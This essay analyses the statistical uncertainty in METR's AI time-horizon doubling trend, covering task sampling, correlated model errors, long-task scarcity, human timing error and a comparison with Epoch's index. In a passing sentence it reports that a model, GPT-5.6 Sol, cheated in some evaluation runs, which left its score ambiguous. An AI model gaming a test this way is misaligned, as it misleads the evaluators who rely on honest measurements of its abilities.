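The ranges are 95% intervals, shown where METR reports them. The 196.5-day figure combines old and new values, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and kept their old values.

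On the original tasks, but not on the new ones, the interval for the series from 2023 includes the long-run doubling time of about 196 days. METR's new estimates are 35% and 57% lower than the old ones for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which makes the trend line steeper. METR attributes the change in trend to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says this happens when a team updates its tasks without rigid selection criteria.

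METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old interval. This is weak reassurance, because the interval shows how much the estimate could vary if all the tasks were redrawn, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set come from the original one.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. A penalty had made every curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table predates this correction.

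### Why the line's own standard error is doubtful

METR's intervals for the doubling time describe how the slope would vary if the same models faced other tasks. An analyst who wants to allow for other models might use the textbook standard error of a slope instead:

SE(b) = s / √( Σ (release date − average release date)² )

Here, s is the models' typical distance from the line. The formula assumes that these distances are independent, so if one model is above the line, the next is no more likely to be above it.

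Successive models share ancestry and come from few labs, so that assumption is hard to defend. Of the 20 models in METR's March analysis, 11 came from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and one from Google. Suppose 11 record-setters come out at equal intervals, and the deviations of neighboring models from the trend have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step between models. The true standard error of the slope is then about 1.4 times the textbook figure, even if the analyst knows s exactly.

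Keeping only record-setters causes other problems. Records can never fall, so the line slopes upwards even if the models differ only by luck. A record also tends to be high partly through luck, like the score of the best of several private variants on Chatbot Arena. Suppose each record is the best of four equally good models, whose measured log horizons have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 for early models and 0.4 for recent ones. Early records would be 23% too long and recent ones 51% too long. This adds 0.3 doublings to the whole trend, which is small compared with the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The real effect is probably smaller, since part of the error comes from tasks that all the models share.

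The list of measured models also has gaps. METR warns that its reporting is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate. Omitting a model that would have set a new record can change the slope of the trend, and resampling tasks can't correct for the omission.

The start date matters more than any of these. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. An analyst who notices a bend in the chart and then tests for a change at that date has in effect tried many dates and reported the best one. In standard large-sample theory, searching most of the series this way raises the threshold for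 a significant change from 1.96 standard errors to roughly 3. With about a dozen models, that threshold is only a rough guide.

### Too few long tasks

Other uncertainty comes from the tasks and would remain even if hundreds of independent labs had built the models. This uncertainty is largest for the newest models, which can complete nearly every task in the suite.

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is nearly 16 months of progress at the post-2023 rate. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, listing it at "at least 16 hours" with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

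More tasks reduce this uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. A METR author, replying to criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

When there are few long tasks, results on short ones can affect the estimated horizon in unexpected ways. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which also raises its predictions for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply.

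METR tried several other curves, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Giving all models the same slope, β, best predicted results on left-out task families, so fitting a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

A few tasks can also change a horizon substantially. Excluding the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all the drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized these five.

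The task lengths are also uncertain. People timed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR finds that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. On private tasks alone, this correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

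An error that affects only the newest models changes the slope of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released just under a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about an hour. A line fitted through only these two models gives a doubling time of about 97 days if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and about 143 days if it is 5 hours 20 minutes.

Scoring also becomes harder. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different values, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and collecting more runs would not show which value to use.

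### Errors that move every model

If every horizon is too long by the same factor c, the error adds log c to every point on a log scale. This moves the line up without changing its slope, so the trend can be more reliable than any individual horizon.

METR treats a task's length as exactly known. An independent re-analysis published on 29 November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), instead accounts for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating the horizons and the doubling time.

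| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is plausible because if failed attempts raised the earliest model's horizon by 28% and the latest model's by 47%, the difference would be only a fifth of a doubling.

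In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those people are equally unrepresentative on short and long tasks, the objection undermines the time horizons but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that it would affect both if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check. Suppose the people timed on ten-hour tasks were twice as fast, relative to a typical professional, as those timed on one-minute tasks, with a smooth change in between. The 9.2 doublings from one minute to ten hours would really be 10.2, and a doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 118, a change of only about a tenth.

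The meaning of a doubling is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty is nearly constant across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

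This could explain part of the steepness after 2024. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes that December. Steady progress in underlying ability would have carried models across the flat stretch quickly and produced a burst of doublings. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that claims of acceleration need a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. A forecast of the horizon itself doesn't need such a scale.

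If tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the 80% horizon could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a typical task, or the length at which it passes 80% of tasks on average. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, if task difficulties vary by 2 in log-odds, the 80% horizon is 3 hours for a typical task but about 1.3 hours on average over tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, uses the average over tasks in his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. The average is the better choice for estimating how often a model will succeed on work of a given length.

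### A comparison with Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. An evaluator would have to resample whole benchmarks for this index, whereas METR resamples task families.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI deals with uncertainty about the shape of the trend, which METR's intervals leave out. It fits seven kinds of trend, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, a line with one bend and several accelerating curves. For the bend it uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter:

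BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of models and L the probability of the data under the fitted trend. Analysts choose the trend with the lowest BIC, which protects against adding a bend for a trivial improvement in fit. However, L is usually calculated as if the models were independent, so a run of related models above the line can look like a bend.

Estimates of the index's growth vary less than METR's doubling times do. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The versions and start dates differ, so the gap is poor evidence that growth has accelerated.

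Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the 80% horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2023. But the five-point rule was fitted to models that METR had measured, so the two figures are not independent.

A November 2026 METR report on Anthropic shows how much a trend estimate can depend on the choice of models and baseline. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 until METR included newer, unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025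 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with other labs. A single company's scores can therefore speed up far more than those of the best models overall.

### Which trend claims hold up

The safest claim is that horizons on METR's kind of task have grown greatly. METR's lowest noise-adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 5 hours, more than 40 times the upper limit of 6.9 minutes for the original GPT-4. No choice of curve, task length or start date comes close to removing that growth.

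| Claim about METR's tasks | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Horizons have grown from minutes to hours since 2023 | Holds in all these analyses |
| The doubling time since 2019 is well under a year | Holds in all these analyses |
| Growth since 2023 is faster than the long-run rate | Clear with the new tasks, uncertain with the original ones |
| Horizons double every 89 days | A start in 2024 and the new tasks |
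| Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend | The 50% success level |
| A recent model has a horizon of exactly 12 hours | The curve, the few long tasks and their estimated lengths |

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success, though well within its interval, and on the trend at 80%. Comparisons between neighboring models are also uncertain. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues from overlapping intervals that the test can't distinguish models whose abilities obviously differ. As with A and B, overlap alone doesn't show this, because METR's models attempted the same tasks.

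A good fit so far is also little help in predicting when growth will slow. METR finds that an exponential curve fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and METR acknowledges that small changes in data from that part can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds more open-ended tasks and longer ones, which addresses the shortage at the top of the range. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about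 110 days, which falls between the January doubling times for the series starting in 2023 and the series starting in 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which would mean that the doubling time carries over to other work better than the horizon itself. Naam disputes that either carries over to real research. From company data, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and he finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If researchers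 give better models harder work, the measured success rate can stay flat while the models improve. A fixed set of tasks avoids that problem but may not resemble the work researchers actually do.
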